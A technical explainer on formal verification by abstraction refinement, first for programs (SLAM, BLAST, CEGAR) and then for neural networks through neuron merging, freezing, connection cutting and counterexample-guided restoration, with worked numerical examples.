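# Abstraction refinement for neural networks without human-meaningful intermediate variables

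## How does abstraction refinement work on programs, and what do networks lack?

Abstraction refinement is a method of formal verification, which tries to prove that a system obeys a rule on every possible input. Testing cannot prove this, because a program may still fail on an input that was not tested. A realistic program has too many possible states to check one by one, so the verifier works on a smaller abstract model. The model permits everything the program can do, and usually some things it cannot. If the model never breaks the rule, neither does the program. If the model does break it, the verifier checks whether the program could do the same. If it could not, the verifier adds detail to the model and starts again.

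Computer scientists automated this method for hardware designs and device drivers around 2000. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applies it to neural networks by merging neurons to shrink a trained network, then undoing some of the merging when the smaller network raises a false alarm. Applying the method to networks is not straightforward, because a trained network contains only numbers. A device driver has named variables and conditions that a programmer wrote, and its abstract model consists of short statements about them, such as "the lock is held".

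### Networks and verification queries

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Write Vᵢ for the column of values in layer i, with layer 1 as the input and layer n as the output. Then

Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ) for each hidden layer, and Vₙ = WₙVₙ₋₁ + Bₙ.

Training determines the weight matrices W and the bias vectors B. ReLU is the function max(0, z), applied to each neuron separately. It keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU is the only nonlinear step, so without it the network would be a single linear function.

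A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on the input and a condition Q that describes the forbidden outputs. The verifier looks for an input x that satisfies P and for which N(x) satisfies Q. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. Elboher and colleagues consider networks with a single output y and forbidden outputs of the form y > c, for a fixed number c. This loses little generality, because a few extra neurons can translate more complicated conditions into that form.

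Many experiments in the field use ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In it, 45 small networks with 300 hidden neurons each replace a large lookup table. Each network receives five numbers about two aircraft (their distance, two angles and two speeds) and returns scores for five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. A typical property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

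The other standard test is the local robustness of an image classifier. P allows every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most a small ε, and Q is the condition that a wrong class scores higher than the right one. To put Q in the form y > c, one adds a neuron ReLU(yⱼ − y_right) for each wrong class j and sums these neurons. The sum exceeds zero exactly when Q holds.

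The problem is NP-complete even for simple networks and properties, and the known methods take time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case. Each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so a network with 300 ReLUs, which is tiny by current standards, allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

*The SLAM Project* (Ball and Rajamani, 2002), a short account of Microsoft's checker for C programs, calls an analysis sound if it reports every true error and complete if every error it reports is a true one. A sound network verifier therefore never passes a network that violates the property, and a complete one never raises a false alarm. In network verification, "complete" also implies that the tool always reaches an answer. Soundness is always relative to assumptions. SLAM's guarantee, for example, covers only C programs in which the expressions `*p` and `*(p+i)` refer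 to the same object. In the single-output setting, an abstract network N̄ is sound if N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every allowed input x, because any upper bound c on N̄'s output is then also an upper bound on N's.

A toy network from Elboher and colleagues' paper shows how a sound abstract model can raise a false alarm. The network has one input x, two hidden neurons, and the output y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). Suppose the allowed inputs run from −1 to 2 and the forbidden output is y > 3. The property holds, because y never exceeds 2. An abstract model that keeps only the range of each hidden neuron has the first between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so it permits outputs up to 2 + 2·1 = 4. It therefore raises an alarm, for example at x = 2, but the real output there is 2, so the counterexample is spurious. The model omits the fact that the two neurons are never both positive. Adding the statement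 "x is at least 0" would restore it, because the second neuron is zero when the statement is true and the first is zero when it is false, which keeps y at or below 2 in both cases.

### Predicate abstraction and the refinement loop

A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the state of a system, such as "x is at least 0". *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (Graf and Saidi, 1997) showed how to build an abstract model from predicates automatically. The user fixes a list of l predicates. An abstract state records which of them are true and which are false, so there are at most 2ˡ complete abstract states, even if the program has infinitely many concrete states. To find where a program step leads from an abstract state, the tool uses a theorem prover to check whether each predicate must be true or must be false after the step. If the prover can establish neither, the tool allows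 both values, so a weak prover makes the model coarser but never unsound.

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (CEGAR), by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, gave the general method in 2000 for refining an abstraction when the chosen predicates are too few. Its small example is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. The abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go", and the property to check is that the light always turns red again. The real light has this property, but the abstract light can stay in "go" forever, because the transition from green to yellow becomes a transition from "go" to itself. CEGAR replays the abstract counterexample on the original system, finds the abstract state where the replay fails, splits that state to remove the counterexample, and checks the new model. Many splits would work, and the coarsest gives the smallest model.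 Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest split is NP-hard, so their tool uses a good split that may not be the coarsest. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 350 symbolic variables, which two existing model checkers could not handle, the tool abstracted 144 of the variables and found a subtle error after three refinements.

### The locking loop, pass by pass

For software, the textbook illustration is a short program that takes and releases a lock. Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, in *Temporal-Safety Proofs for Systems Code*, use it to introduce BLAST, a checker for C programs from Berkeley:

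```
1:  do {
        lock();
        old = new;
2:      if (*) {
3:          unlock();
            new++;
        }
4:  } while (new != old);
5:  unlock();
```

The star stands for a condition that the checker does not model, so either branch is possible. The program must never call `lock` while it holds the lock or `unlock` while it does not, and it obeys this rule. If it skips the branch, `new` still equals `old`, so the loop ends with the lock held and the last `unlock` is legal. If it takes the branch, it releases the lock but also increases `new`, so the loop runs again and retakes the lock.

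BLAST begins by tracking only whether the lock is held. Following the program forwards, it finds the lock free at point 1, held at points 2 and 3, and free again at point 4. Because the model contains no information about `new` and `old` at the loop condition, it allows the program to leave the loop and call `unlock` on a free lock at point 5, which is an error.

Next BLAST checks this path against the real program, working backwards from the error. The program fails at point 5 only if the lock is free, and it gets there from point 4 only if `new` equals `old`. Before the increment, `new + 1` must therefore equal `old`. Before the assignment `old = new`, `new + 1` must equal `new`, which is impossible. The counterexample is therefore spurious, and BLAST extracts the predicate `new = old` from the proof that the path is impossible.

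On the second forward pass, the model tracks both facts. After the branch, the lock is free and `new` differs from `old`, so the program cannot leave the loop. It returns to point 1 with the lock free, a case the search has already covered. If the program skips the branch, it leaves the loop with the lock held. No path now reaches an error, so the proof is finished. The table shows the path through the branch.

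| Point | First pass: lock only | Needed for the error | Second pass: lock and `new = old` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free | free, `new + 1 = new` (impossible) | free |
| 2 | held | held, `new + 1 = old` | held, equal |
| 3 | held | held, `new + 1 = old` | held, equal |
| 4 | free | free, `new = old` | free, not equal |
| 5 | free, so `unlock` fails | free | out of reach |

SLAM runs the same loop with separate tools for building the model, searching it and finding new predicates. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, a 2011 retrospective, illustrates the loop with a driver that takes a lock if x > 0, does some work, and releases the lock if x > 0. If the model tracks only the lock, it allows a path that skips the first `if` and enters the second, which adding the predicate x > 0 rules out.

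The loop is not guaranteed to end. Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2002), in *Lazy Abstraction*, proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether some finite set of predicates suffices for a given program and property, and a tool may keep adding predicates until it runs out of memory. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010) list this and the shortcuts tools take for speed among the reasons CEGAR tools report false alarms in practice. Even so, according to the SLAM retrospective, the tool reached a definite result in 97% of cases for one large class of Windows drivers and in all cases for another.

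### Must people understand the predicates?

Abstraction tools for programs can find predicates without people saying what matters in the program. Graf and Saidi's tool takes its starting predicates from the conditions in the program and in the property. With 19 predicates taken from the conditions of a Philips communication protocol, it built a model of 475 states in five hours, and the researchers verified the protocol on such models without supplying any of the auxiliary facts that earlier proofs had needed. Users can also add predicates, and for a simpler protocol Graf and Saidi added one about the last message sent. Clarke and colleagues took their starting formulas from the program's conditions automatically. BLAST can start with no predicates and derive even one as easy to understand as "the lock is held" from a spurious counterexample.

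Later versions of these tools get their predicates from interpolants, formulas that explain why a path is impossible. If an impossible path is cut in two, the formula A that describes the steps before the cut contradicts the formula B that describes the steps after it. *Guiding Craig Interpolation with Domain-specific Abstractions* (Rümmer and Subotić, 2013) defines an interpolant as a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and mentions only symbols that occur in both. When the failing path of the locking loop is cut at point 2, A contains the assignment `old = new`, and B contains the increment of `new` and the test that the new value equals `old`. The formula `old = new` follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that both halves share. This is the predicate that BLAST needed, and a prover can compute it without any information about what a lock is. The condition on shared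 symbols also keeps interpolants local, so that they relate the values that variables have at the cut. *Abstractions from proofs* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2004) requires this of a parsimonious abstraction, which at each point in the program contains only the relationships between current values that the proof needs.

The predicates come from the text of a program that a person wrote, even though nobody has to understand them. For example, `new = old` is the negation of the loop condition, and `x > 0` appears twice in the driver. Ball and Rajamani report that most of the predicates SLAM generated were simple equalities, and that its refinement loop had ended within 20 iterations on every driver so far.

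Sometimes the right predicate does not appear in the program text. Rümmer and Subotić give a program that starts with `i = 0` and `x = j`, adds one to both `i` and `x` in a loop until `i` reaches 50, and then asserts that `x` is at least 50 if `j` was 0. A tool that learns from one failing path at a time can collect a new fact for every turn of the loop, first `i = 1`, then `i = 2`, and so on. The relation `x = i + j` holds on every turn and, with the exit condition, is enough to prove the assertion. The program never states this relation, but it is a short equation over three of the program's variables, so a search could find it.

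Jhala and McMillan (2006) point out that predicate abstraction takes time at least exponential in the number of predicates, so a practical tool has to find a set that is both sufficient and small. Programs often have such a set because of how people build them. Ball and Rajamani expected SLAM to do well on programs that follow an underlying protocol with finitely many states. They note that a video driver may move huge amounts of data, but almost none of it affects how the driver interacts with the operating system. When a rule for a new Windows driver interface was awkward to express in SLAM's specification language, the designers even tried to change the interface.

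### What a trained network lacks

Formally, all of this machinery can apply to neural networks. A ReLU network can be written as a program with a line for each weighted sum and an `if` for each ReLU. This program has variables, branch conditions and impossible paths, and interpolants exist for it too. It has no loops or pointers, and refinement by restoring merged neurons must end, at worst with the original network. But the predicates that can be read off this program are poor.

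A theorem prover does not need the name `LOCK`, but the name indicates that a programmer reserved the variable for one job and that the rest of the code does not use it. In BLAST's example, the variable comes from the specification, whereas the specification of a network query covers only the network's inputs and outputs. For ACAS Xu, P constrains distances and speeds, Q constrains the score of an advisory, and neither refers to the 300 neurons between them. For a robustness query, even the input condition is only a range for each pixel.

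A network has many branch conditions, but they carry little information. In the program, `new != old` decides whether the loop runs again and whether the program still needs the lock. In a network, the condition inside a ReLU is the sign of a weighted sum over the whole preceding layer, and it decides whether one more term enters the sums of the next layer. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such conditions, all of the same form. A tool cannot track all of them because the work grows exponentially with their number, and nothing in the text of the network indicates which few to track.

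The deepest difference is that a network need not contain any single intermediate quantity that settles the property. At point 4 of the locking loop, the model can keep two facts about what has happened so far and drop the rest without loss. A network's output is a sum to which many neurons in the last hidden layer each contribute a little, so fixing the sign of one neuron may tighten the output bound only slightly and fail to remove the false alarm. A single predicate was enough in the toy network above, but that network has only two hidden neurons. In a real network, an interpolant at a hidden layer might be a formula about hundreds of neurons, no simpler than the network it was meant to summarise. This is an expectation based on how networks are built, and no theorem rules out a particular network having a neuron that works like a lock variable, but ordinary training does nothing to produce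 one.

Choosing a predicate for a program determines both which states are grouped together in the model and which distinction a refinement adds. Without good predicates, these become separate problems. The first is deciding which neurons, or which of their values, a single abstract element can represent while N(x) ≤ N̄(x) still holds. The second is deciding what to refine, since a false alarm shows that the model is too coarse somewhere among hundreds of groupings but not where. Elboher and colleagues have a strict condition for which neurons may share a group, but they use heuristics to choose among the groupings that satisfy it and to decide which one to undo.

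## How can neurons be merged so that a proof about the smaller network still holds?

Merging two neurons changes the values that reach every later layer, and so changes the output for most inputs. The property forbids only values of the single output y above a threshold c, so a proof about the merged network still holds for the original if the merged network's output N̄(x) is never below the original output N(x). Elboher and colleagues guarantee this by restricting which neurons can be merged and by fixing how the merged neuron gets its weights.

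### Giving every neuron one direction

In an ordinary network, raising a hidden neuron's value can have mixed effects on the output. The neuron may have a positive weight to one neuron in the next layer and a negative weight to another, and those neurons may in turn push the output up or down. Elboher and colleagues remove this ambiguity by duplicating neurons before merging any.

The first step is to replace each hidden neuron with two copies. Both copies keep all the incoming weights, so both have the original neuron's value. One copy keeps only the positive outgoing weights and the other only the negative ones. Each neuron in the next layer still receives the same total, so the output does not change.

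They then work backwards from the output, which counts as increasing. Once every neuron in a layer has a label, they copy each neuron of the preceding layer again, so that one copy leads only to increasing neurons and the other only to decreasing ones. The label of each copy follows from its outgoing weights:

| Outgoing weights | Copy leads to increasing neurons | Copy leads to decreasing neurons |
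|---|---|---|
| Positive | increasing | decreasing |
| Negative | decreasing | increasing |

An increasing neuron is one whose growth can never lower the output. (The paper's formal definition requires the output to rise strictly, but a neuron fails that test whenever a later ReLU blocks its signal, and the argument below does not need it.)

In the worst case, this turns each hidden neuron into four, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons can grow to 1,200 before any are merged. Merging as many as the rules allow then leaves at most four neurons in each of the six hidden layers, or 24 in all.

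### The merge rule and its proof

Two neurons may merge if they are in the same hidden layer and have the same label and the same sign of outgoing weights. Let a and b be two increasing neurons and t the abstract neuron that replaces them. For every neuron p in the preceding layer and every neuron q in the next one, the new weights are

w(p,t) = max(w(p,a), w(p,b)) and w(t,q) = w(a,q) + w(b,q).

Merging two decreasing neurons uses the minimum of their incoming weights instead of the maximum, and still sums their outgoing weights. Elboher and colleagues assume that all biases are zero. This loses no generality, because a bias is equivalent to a weight from an extra neuron whose value is always 1, so it follows the same rule as the other incoming weights.

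Their paper omits the proof that N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for lack of space, but it is short. Write uₚ for the value of neuron p on some input x, and suppose that no uₚ is negative. Then

Σₚ max(w(p,a), w(p,b))·uₚ ≥ Σₚ w(p,a)·uₚ,

and the same holds with b in place of a on the right. ReLU never falls when its argument rises, so the value of t is at least the value of a and at least the value of b.

A later neuron q receives (w(a,q) + w(b,q))·t from t, which is what it would receive in the original network if a and b both had the value t. The merged network therefore returns what the original would return if a and then b were raised to t. Both neurons are increasing, so neither change can lower the output, and N̄(x) ≥ N(x). If a and b are decreasing, t is the minimum of their values, so t is at or below both, and lowering a decreasing neuron cannot lower the output either.

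The argument also covers repeated merging. A neuron's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and sums, maxima and minima of such weights keep that sign, so the labels stay correct after each merge. The order of merges within a layer makes no difference.

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) point out in *Abstraction and Refinement* that the order of merging matters across neighbouring layers. Suppose p₁ feeds a with weight 1 and b with weight 0, p₂ feeds a with weight 0 and b with weight 1, and all four neurons are increasing. Merging p₁ and p₂ first gives a combined neuron with weight 1 to each of a and b, and then merging a and b leaves a weight of 1. Merging a and b first gives a weight of 1 from each of p₁ and p₂, and then merging p₁ and p₂ adds these to give 2. Both results are sound, but the second is looser, and a tool that later restores neurons has to take the order into account.

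### Three neurons become one

Elboher and colleagues illustrate the rule with three increasing neurons that receive two values, x₁ and x₂, which we assume lie between 0 and 1. The neurons' incoming weights are (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). The paper gives the third neuron an outgoing weight of 4 and the first two a total of 8, so we assume the first two have 4 each.

| Network | Output | Value at (1, 0) |
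|---|---|---|
| Original | 4·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 4·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) | 4 + 16 + 8 = 28 |
| First two merged | 8·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) | 32 + 8 = 40 |
| All three merged | 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 48 |

Every term is largest at (1, 0), so 28 and 48 are also the highest outputs of the original and the fully merged network, respectively. A verifier can use the merged network to prove that y never exceeds 50, but not that y never exceeds 30, although the original network satisfies that bound too.

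The precision lost in a merge depends on the pair. The error comes from replacing two different incoming weights with one, so Elboher and colleagues suggest merging the pair whose largest difference in incoming weights is smallest. Among these three neurons, the largest difference is 3 for the first and second, 2 for the second and third, and 1 for the first and third. The heuristic therefore merges the first and third, which gives 32 at (1, 0). The other two merges give 36 and 40, so the heuristic ranks the pairs correctly on this input. A tool can merge in this order until some sampled input violates the property in the abstract network, or it can merge everything the rules allow and rely on refinement to restore precision.

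### When inputs can be negative

The proof assumes that no incoming value is negative, because taking the larger of two weights can lower a weighted sum if the weight multiplies a negative value. This assumption holds from the second hidden layer onwards, where the incoming values are ReLU outputs and so are never negative. It may not hold for the first hidden layer, which receives the network's inputs, because those can be negative.

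Merging neurons by this rule can make a proof invalid. In the toy network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 2, both neurons have positive outgoing weights, so both are increasing and the rule lets them merge. Their incoming weights are 1 and −1, so the merged network is 3·ReLU(x). At x = −1 it returns 0, while the original returns 2. If the allowed inputs ran only from −1 to −0.5, the merged network would return 0 on all of them, and a verifier would wrongly conclude that y never exceeds 0.5, when y is at least 1 for every allowed input.

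Elboher and colleagues mention the condition when they explain their three-neuron example, where x₁ and x₂ are outputs of ReLUs and so non-negative, but they state the general lemma for every x. Liu and colleagues, whose tool NARv builds on the same idea, also state that merging is sound for each input x. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) reuses publicly released merging code and works through an example with inputs between 20 and 21. None of these descriptions includes a step for negative inputs, and NARv's README mentions no restriction on them.

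The omission is harmless for images with pixel values from 0 to 1, but it could matter for ACAS Xu, where two of the five inputs are angles that can be negative. The tools' counterexamples are valid either way, because the tools check them on the original network. Their proofs on ACAS Xu are valid only if the code handles the first hidden layer correctly or the merges there happened to raise the output anyway.

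If the input condition P gives each input a lower bound, one can repair the rule by subtracting that bound from the input and compensating in the biases of the first hidden layer. In the toy network, x′ = x + 1 runs from 0 to 3, and the two neurons become ReLU(x′ − 1) and ReLU(−x′ + 1). Taking the larger weight and the larger bias gives 3·ReLU(x′ + 1). At x = −1 this returns 3, which is above the original network's 2, but at x = 2 it returns 12, where the original returns 2. An alternative to shifting the inputs is to leave the first hidden layer unmerged, which in an ACAS Xu network means keeping 50 neurons.

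A proof that an independent program can check would settle doubts of this kind. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose building such a proof in two parts. One part shows that the abstract network has no counterexample, and the other shows that the original then has none either. They want this proof because verifiers can contain bugs even when their algorithms are sound in theory. They formalise a different merging step, which removes a group of neurons and widens the biases of the next layer into intervals that cover everything the group could contribute on the allowed inputs. This step therefore needs neither labels nor non-negative inputs. They present only a design and leave its implementation and evaluation for later.

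### Fewer copies and constant neurons

The proof of the merge rule uses a neuron's direction but not the sign of its outgoing weights, so Liu and colleagues drop the sign from the classification. Each hidden neuron then needs at most two copies. One copy keeps every connection through which a rise in the neuron raises the output, which are the positive weights to increasing neurons and the negative weights to decreasing ones. The other copy keeps the rest.

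Liu and colleagues give the example of a neuron with a weight of 2 to an increasing neuron, 4 to a decreasing neuron and −1 to another increasing neuron. The older method makes three copies, one for each connection. Liu and colleagues make two, because the second and third connections both lower the output when the neuron's value rises. With their method, an ACAS Xu network grows to at most 600 hidden neurons, and complete merging can reduce each layer to two.

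They also add an operation called Freeze, which replaces a single neuron with a constant. Freeze sets an increasing neuron to its upper bound over the allowed inputs and a decreasing neuron to its lower bound. Either change can only raise the network's output or leave it the same. A constant neuron needs no incoming weights, so a further step adds its contribution to the next layer's biases and deletes the neuron.

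In Liu and colleagues' example, a network returns 5 at the input (1, 1), merging its two neurons gives 15, and freezing one of them gives 7. The numbers in their text fit the network

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2),

with inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 1) the two neurons have the values 1 and 3, so y = 2 + 3 = 5. Merging gives 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂ + 2), which is 15. The first neuron ranges from 0 to 2, so freezing it gives 4 + ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2), which is 7.

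Merging gives a loose bound here because the incoming weights, 1 and 4, are far apart. Freeze does not use the incoming weights and loses precision only when the neuron is below its bound. The highest output over all allowed inputs is 10 for the original network, 18 for the merged one and 10 for the frozen one, so Freeze happens to give the exact bound.

Freezing is not always better than merging. At (0, 1), the same original network returns 0, the merged one 3 and the frozen one 4. Freezing also discards any relation between neurons, so a layer whose neurons are all frozen keeps only its bounds. In the toy network with ReLU(x) and 2·ReLU(−x), freezing both neurons gives the constant 2 + 2·1 = 4, the same bound that caused a false alarm when the abstract model kept only the neurons' ranges.

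NARv estimates each neuron's value as the midpoint of its bounds and picks the neuron with the lowest estimate, on the assumption that it contributes least to the output. It then chooses whichever operation has the smaller estimated loss. For freezing, the estimated loss is the distance from the midpoint to the bound. For merging, it is the sum of the two neurons' estimated values, each multiplied by the relative change in that neuron's incoming weights. In the example above, the first neuron has the lower midpoint, 1. Freezing it has an estimated loss of 1, compared with about 2.4 for merging it with the second neuron, so the tool freezes it.

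Freezing a neuron requires valid bounds, and merging neurons in an earlier layer can change its range. Recomputing the bounds after every step would be slow, but Liu and colleagues prove that computing them once, on the original network, is enough. Any sequence of merges and freezes produces the same network as a reordered sequence in which all the freezes come first, from the last layer backwards. In that order, every neuron still has its original inputs when the tool freezes it, so its original bounds apply.

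### Raising the threshold

Cohen and colleagues keep the merge rule and try to compensate for its error by changing the property. Their example passes x through two neurons with incoming weights 10 and 1 and outgoing weights 3 and 4. For x between 20 and 21, the output lies between 680 and 714. The merged network computes 7·ReLU(10x), which lies between 1,400 and 1,470, so the forbidden condition, an output above 800, causes a false alarm. But the merged output exceeds the original by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 on every allowed input, so the threshold for the merged network can soundly be raised to 800 + 686 = 1,486. The merged output never exceeds this threshold, which proves that the original output never exceeds 800.

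In general, if N(x) + d ≤ N̄(x) for every allowed x, the verifier may replace the threshold c with c + d. A useful d is hard to find. Cohen and colleagues compute a lower bound l on the merged network's output and an upper bound u on the original network's output, and set d = l − u if this is positive. Suppose the verifier then proves that the merged output never exceeds c + l − u. The merged output is never below l, so l ≤ c + l − u, which means u ≤ c. Since the original output never exceeds u, the property already followed from u alone. In the example, 714 is below 800, so the merged network was unnecessary.

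If u is greater than c and d is positive, the new threshold lies below l, and every allowed input becomes a counterexample in the abstract network. Computing d from the difference between the two networks' outputs at the same input, rather than from the merged network's lowest output and the original's highest, would avoid this problem.

### Convolutional networks

In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from a small window of the preceding layer, and all neurons use the same short list of weights, called the kernel. For a one-dimensional layer with a kernel of k weights, the value at position i is b + W₀Uᵢ + W₁Uᵢ₊₁ + … + Wₖ₋₁Uᵢ₊ₖ₋₁, where U holds the preceding layer's values and b is a shared bias. Verifiers usually convert such layers into fully connected ones, which discards this compact form.

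In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) take advantage of the small windows by cutting connections instead of merging neurons. Their tool, CNN-Abs, computes lower and upper bounds for the neurons of one layer. It then deletes the connections into those neurons and treats each neuron as a new input that may take any value within its bounds. Finally, it removes every earlier neuron that no longer has a path to the output.

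This is sound because the new inputs can still take the values that the original network produces, although the abstract network also allows combinations that the original does not. In the introductory example, the input x lies between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons both equal x. Their contributions cancel, so the output y is always 0. After the tool replaces one of these neurons with a new input, the verifier may give it a value different from x, and y can reach 2. The verifier can still use the abstract network to prove that y stays below 5, but it raises a false alarm when checking whether y ≥ 1 is possible.

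The example has negative inputs and needs no labels, since the construction does not depend on the direction in which a neuron moves the output. The construction is closely related to Freeze. If a cut neuron is increasing, the verifier's worst case is the neuron's upper bound, the constant Freeze would have used. Without labels, the verifier has to cover the neuron's whole range.

Cutting pays off only if it disconnects many earlier neurons. In a fully connected network nearly every neuron still reaches the output by another route, so Ostrovsky and colleagues expect the saving there to be negligible. In a convolutional network, cutting one neuron can free a cone of earlier neurons that feed only its window. CNN-Abs therefore starts with the deepest convolutional or max-pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it, and cuts the connections into all of its neurons. (A max-pooling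 neuron returns the largest value in its window.)

The result is a smaller fully connected network that existing verifiers can process. Its precision depends on the computed bounds, so Ostrovsky and colleagues also derive tighter linear bounds for the maximum function, which lower the upper bound on the output of a small example network from 7 to 6.5. They leave the combination of cutting and merging to future work.

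### Which activation functions the merge rule allows

The proof of the merge rule uses the monotonicity of ReLU twice. First, the merged neuron has a larger weighted sum, so monotonicity ensures that its value is at least as large as those of the neurons it replaces. Second, every later activation must preserve the direction of a change, or the labels "increasing" and "decreasing" would be wrong. Max-pooling meets both conditions, and Elboher and colleagues note that ReLUs can encode it. Liu and colleagues write that their approach could handle any monotonic activation, such as sigmoid or tanh, but they tested only ReLU.

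The rule needs non-negative values as well as monotonicity. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, so sigmoid networks satisfy both conditions after the first layer. Tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the problem with negative inputs returns in every layer. If a tanh neuron has the value −0.5 and feeds two neurons with weights 1 and 2, taking the larger weight lowers a contribution of −0.5 to −1. Adding 1 to every tanh output and correcting the next layer's biases restores the guarantee, just as shifting the inputs does.

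No such shift helps with GELU, an activation common in language models, which falls slightly below zero before it rises. Raising the input of a GELU neuron lowers its output in one range and raises it in another, so the neurons before it have no fixed direction. Attention layers cause a similar difficulty because they multiply activations together, and the effect of raising one factor depends on the sign of the other. Liu and colleagues also list recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier values back in, as an open problem.

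## How does a spurious counterexample decide which neurons to restore?

When the back-end verifier (the existing tool that the loop calls on each abstract network) returns a spurious counterexample x, Elboher and colleagues restore one or more of the original neurons from the abstract neurons that replaced them. They use heuristics to choose which neurons to restore and how much to merge at the start. A poor heuristic slows verification, but it cannot produce a wrong answer as long as the output of every network in the sequence is at least as large as the original's on every input.

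### Why the loop ends

After merging, each hidden layer is a set of groups, with one abstract neuron for each group. Restoring a neuron splits one group in two. If N̄ is the network before this step and N̄′ the network after it, Elboher and colleagues require

N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every allowed x.

The first inequality holds because N̄′ is a merged version of N. The second holds because one more merge turns N̄′ back into N̄.

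All merging happens before the first call to the verifier, and later rounds only restore neurons. Each restoration adds a neuron, so after finitely many rounds no merged neurons remain. The network then gives the same outputs as the original, so it cannot produce a spurious counterexample. The loop therefore terminates as long as each call to the back-end verifier does, whereas predicate refinement for programs has no such guarantee.

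The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds because the loop returns to the network with the duplicated neurons, not to the smaller original. For ACAS Xu, going from 24 hidden neurons to 1,200 could take 1,176 restorations and produce a network that is harder to verify than the original.

### Scoring the neurons

Elboher and colleagues look for the concrete neuron that the merge has distorted most at x. For a concrete neuron v in an abstract neuron v̄, and a neuron u in the preceding layer, they compute

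|w(u,v) − w̄(u,v̄)| · |v(x) − v̄(x)|.

For each u, the tool multiplies the change in an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value at the counterexample. The largest product is the score of v, and the tool restores the neuron with the highest score.

Their example is the three-neuron network from the previous section, fully merged into 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). The spurious counterexample is (1, 0), where the abstract neuron has the value 4. The last column of the table gives the highest output after restoring each neuron alone. As before, the outgoing weights are 4 each and the inputs are between 0 and 1.

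| Neuron | Value at (1, 0) | Largest weight change | Score | Highest output if restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| Second | 4 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 4 | 40 |

The tool restores the first neuron, which lowers the bound from 48 to 36. This is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 40.

The best choice, however, is the second neuron, which has a score of zero. Its weights are the maxima used by the abstract neuron, so the merge has not changed it, but it is the reason the other two are too high. Without it, the first and third neurons share the much smaller weights 2 and −2. If the property were that the output never exceeds 34, restoring the second neuron would be enough to prove it. A tool following the scoring rule would instead restore the first neuron, get another false alarm, and then restore the third, which brings back the original network.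 It could avoid this by computing the abstract output at x once for each candidate, though this would take more evaluations.

In NARv, Liu and colleagues use a different score, which they call profit. A frozen neuron's profit is the distance between its true value at x and the constant that replaced it. A merged neuron's profit is the absolute difference between the sum of the concrete values and the abstract value, which is |1 + 4 + 2 − 4| = 3 in the example. As printed, this formula can give a positive profit even when merging caused no error, as with two identical neurons with the value 4, whose profit is |4 + 4 − 4| = 4.

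NARv also keeps restoring neurons until x no longer violates the property, and only then calls the verifier again. Elboher and colleagues' algorithm calls the verifier after every restoration, even if x is still a counterexample. Liu and colleagues do not test the effect of these choices separately from the rest of their tool.

In 2025, Liu, Dong and colleagues, in *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, introduced a third score with their tool ARVerifier. It multiplies three quantities:

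- the sum of the changes in the incoming weights, each multiplied by the preceding neuron's value at x;
- the sum of the changes in the outgoing weights;
- 1/2ⁱ, where i is the number of the layer.

A weight change therefore does not affect the score if the preceding neuron is zero at x, whereas Elboher and colleagues' rule may choose a neuron because of such a weight. The last factor favours early layers, where an error passes through more of the network. In the three-neuron example, the product of the first two factors is 3 · 8 = 24 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 · 8 = 16 for the third, so ARVerifier would also restore the first neuron.

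### Why the order of restoring matters

The inequality N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x) can fail when a tool undoes merges in neighbouring layers in the wrong order. In the earlier example, p₁ feeds only a and p₂ feeds only b, each with weight 1. Here, a and b also each feed the output with weight 1. The tool merges p₁ and p₂ into p, then a and b into t, and the weight from p to t is 1. When p₁, p₂ and p all equal 1, t also equals 1, and the output is 2.

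Now suppose the tool restores p₁ and p₂ but leaves a and b merged. No earlier network had weights from p₁ and p₂ to t, so the tool has to construct them. If it applies the merge rule to the original weights, both new weights are 1, t becomes 2 and the output rises to 4. Proofs about this network are still valid, but the step has made the abstraction looser. If the tool instead reuses the old weights into a, which are 1 and 0, the abstraction is unsound, because on an input where p₁ is 0 and p₂ is 1, the new network returns 0 and the original returns 1.

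NARv prevents both errors with a dependency graph, which records the earlier steps that each merge or freeze depends on. A merge depends on the earlier merges that produced its two neurons and on earlier merges in the two neighbouring layers. Every step also depends on earlier freezes in later layers. NARv may reverse a step only if no remaining step depends on it. In the example, it must separate a and b before it separates p₁ and p₂.

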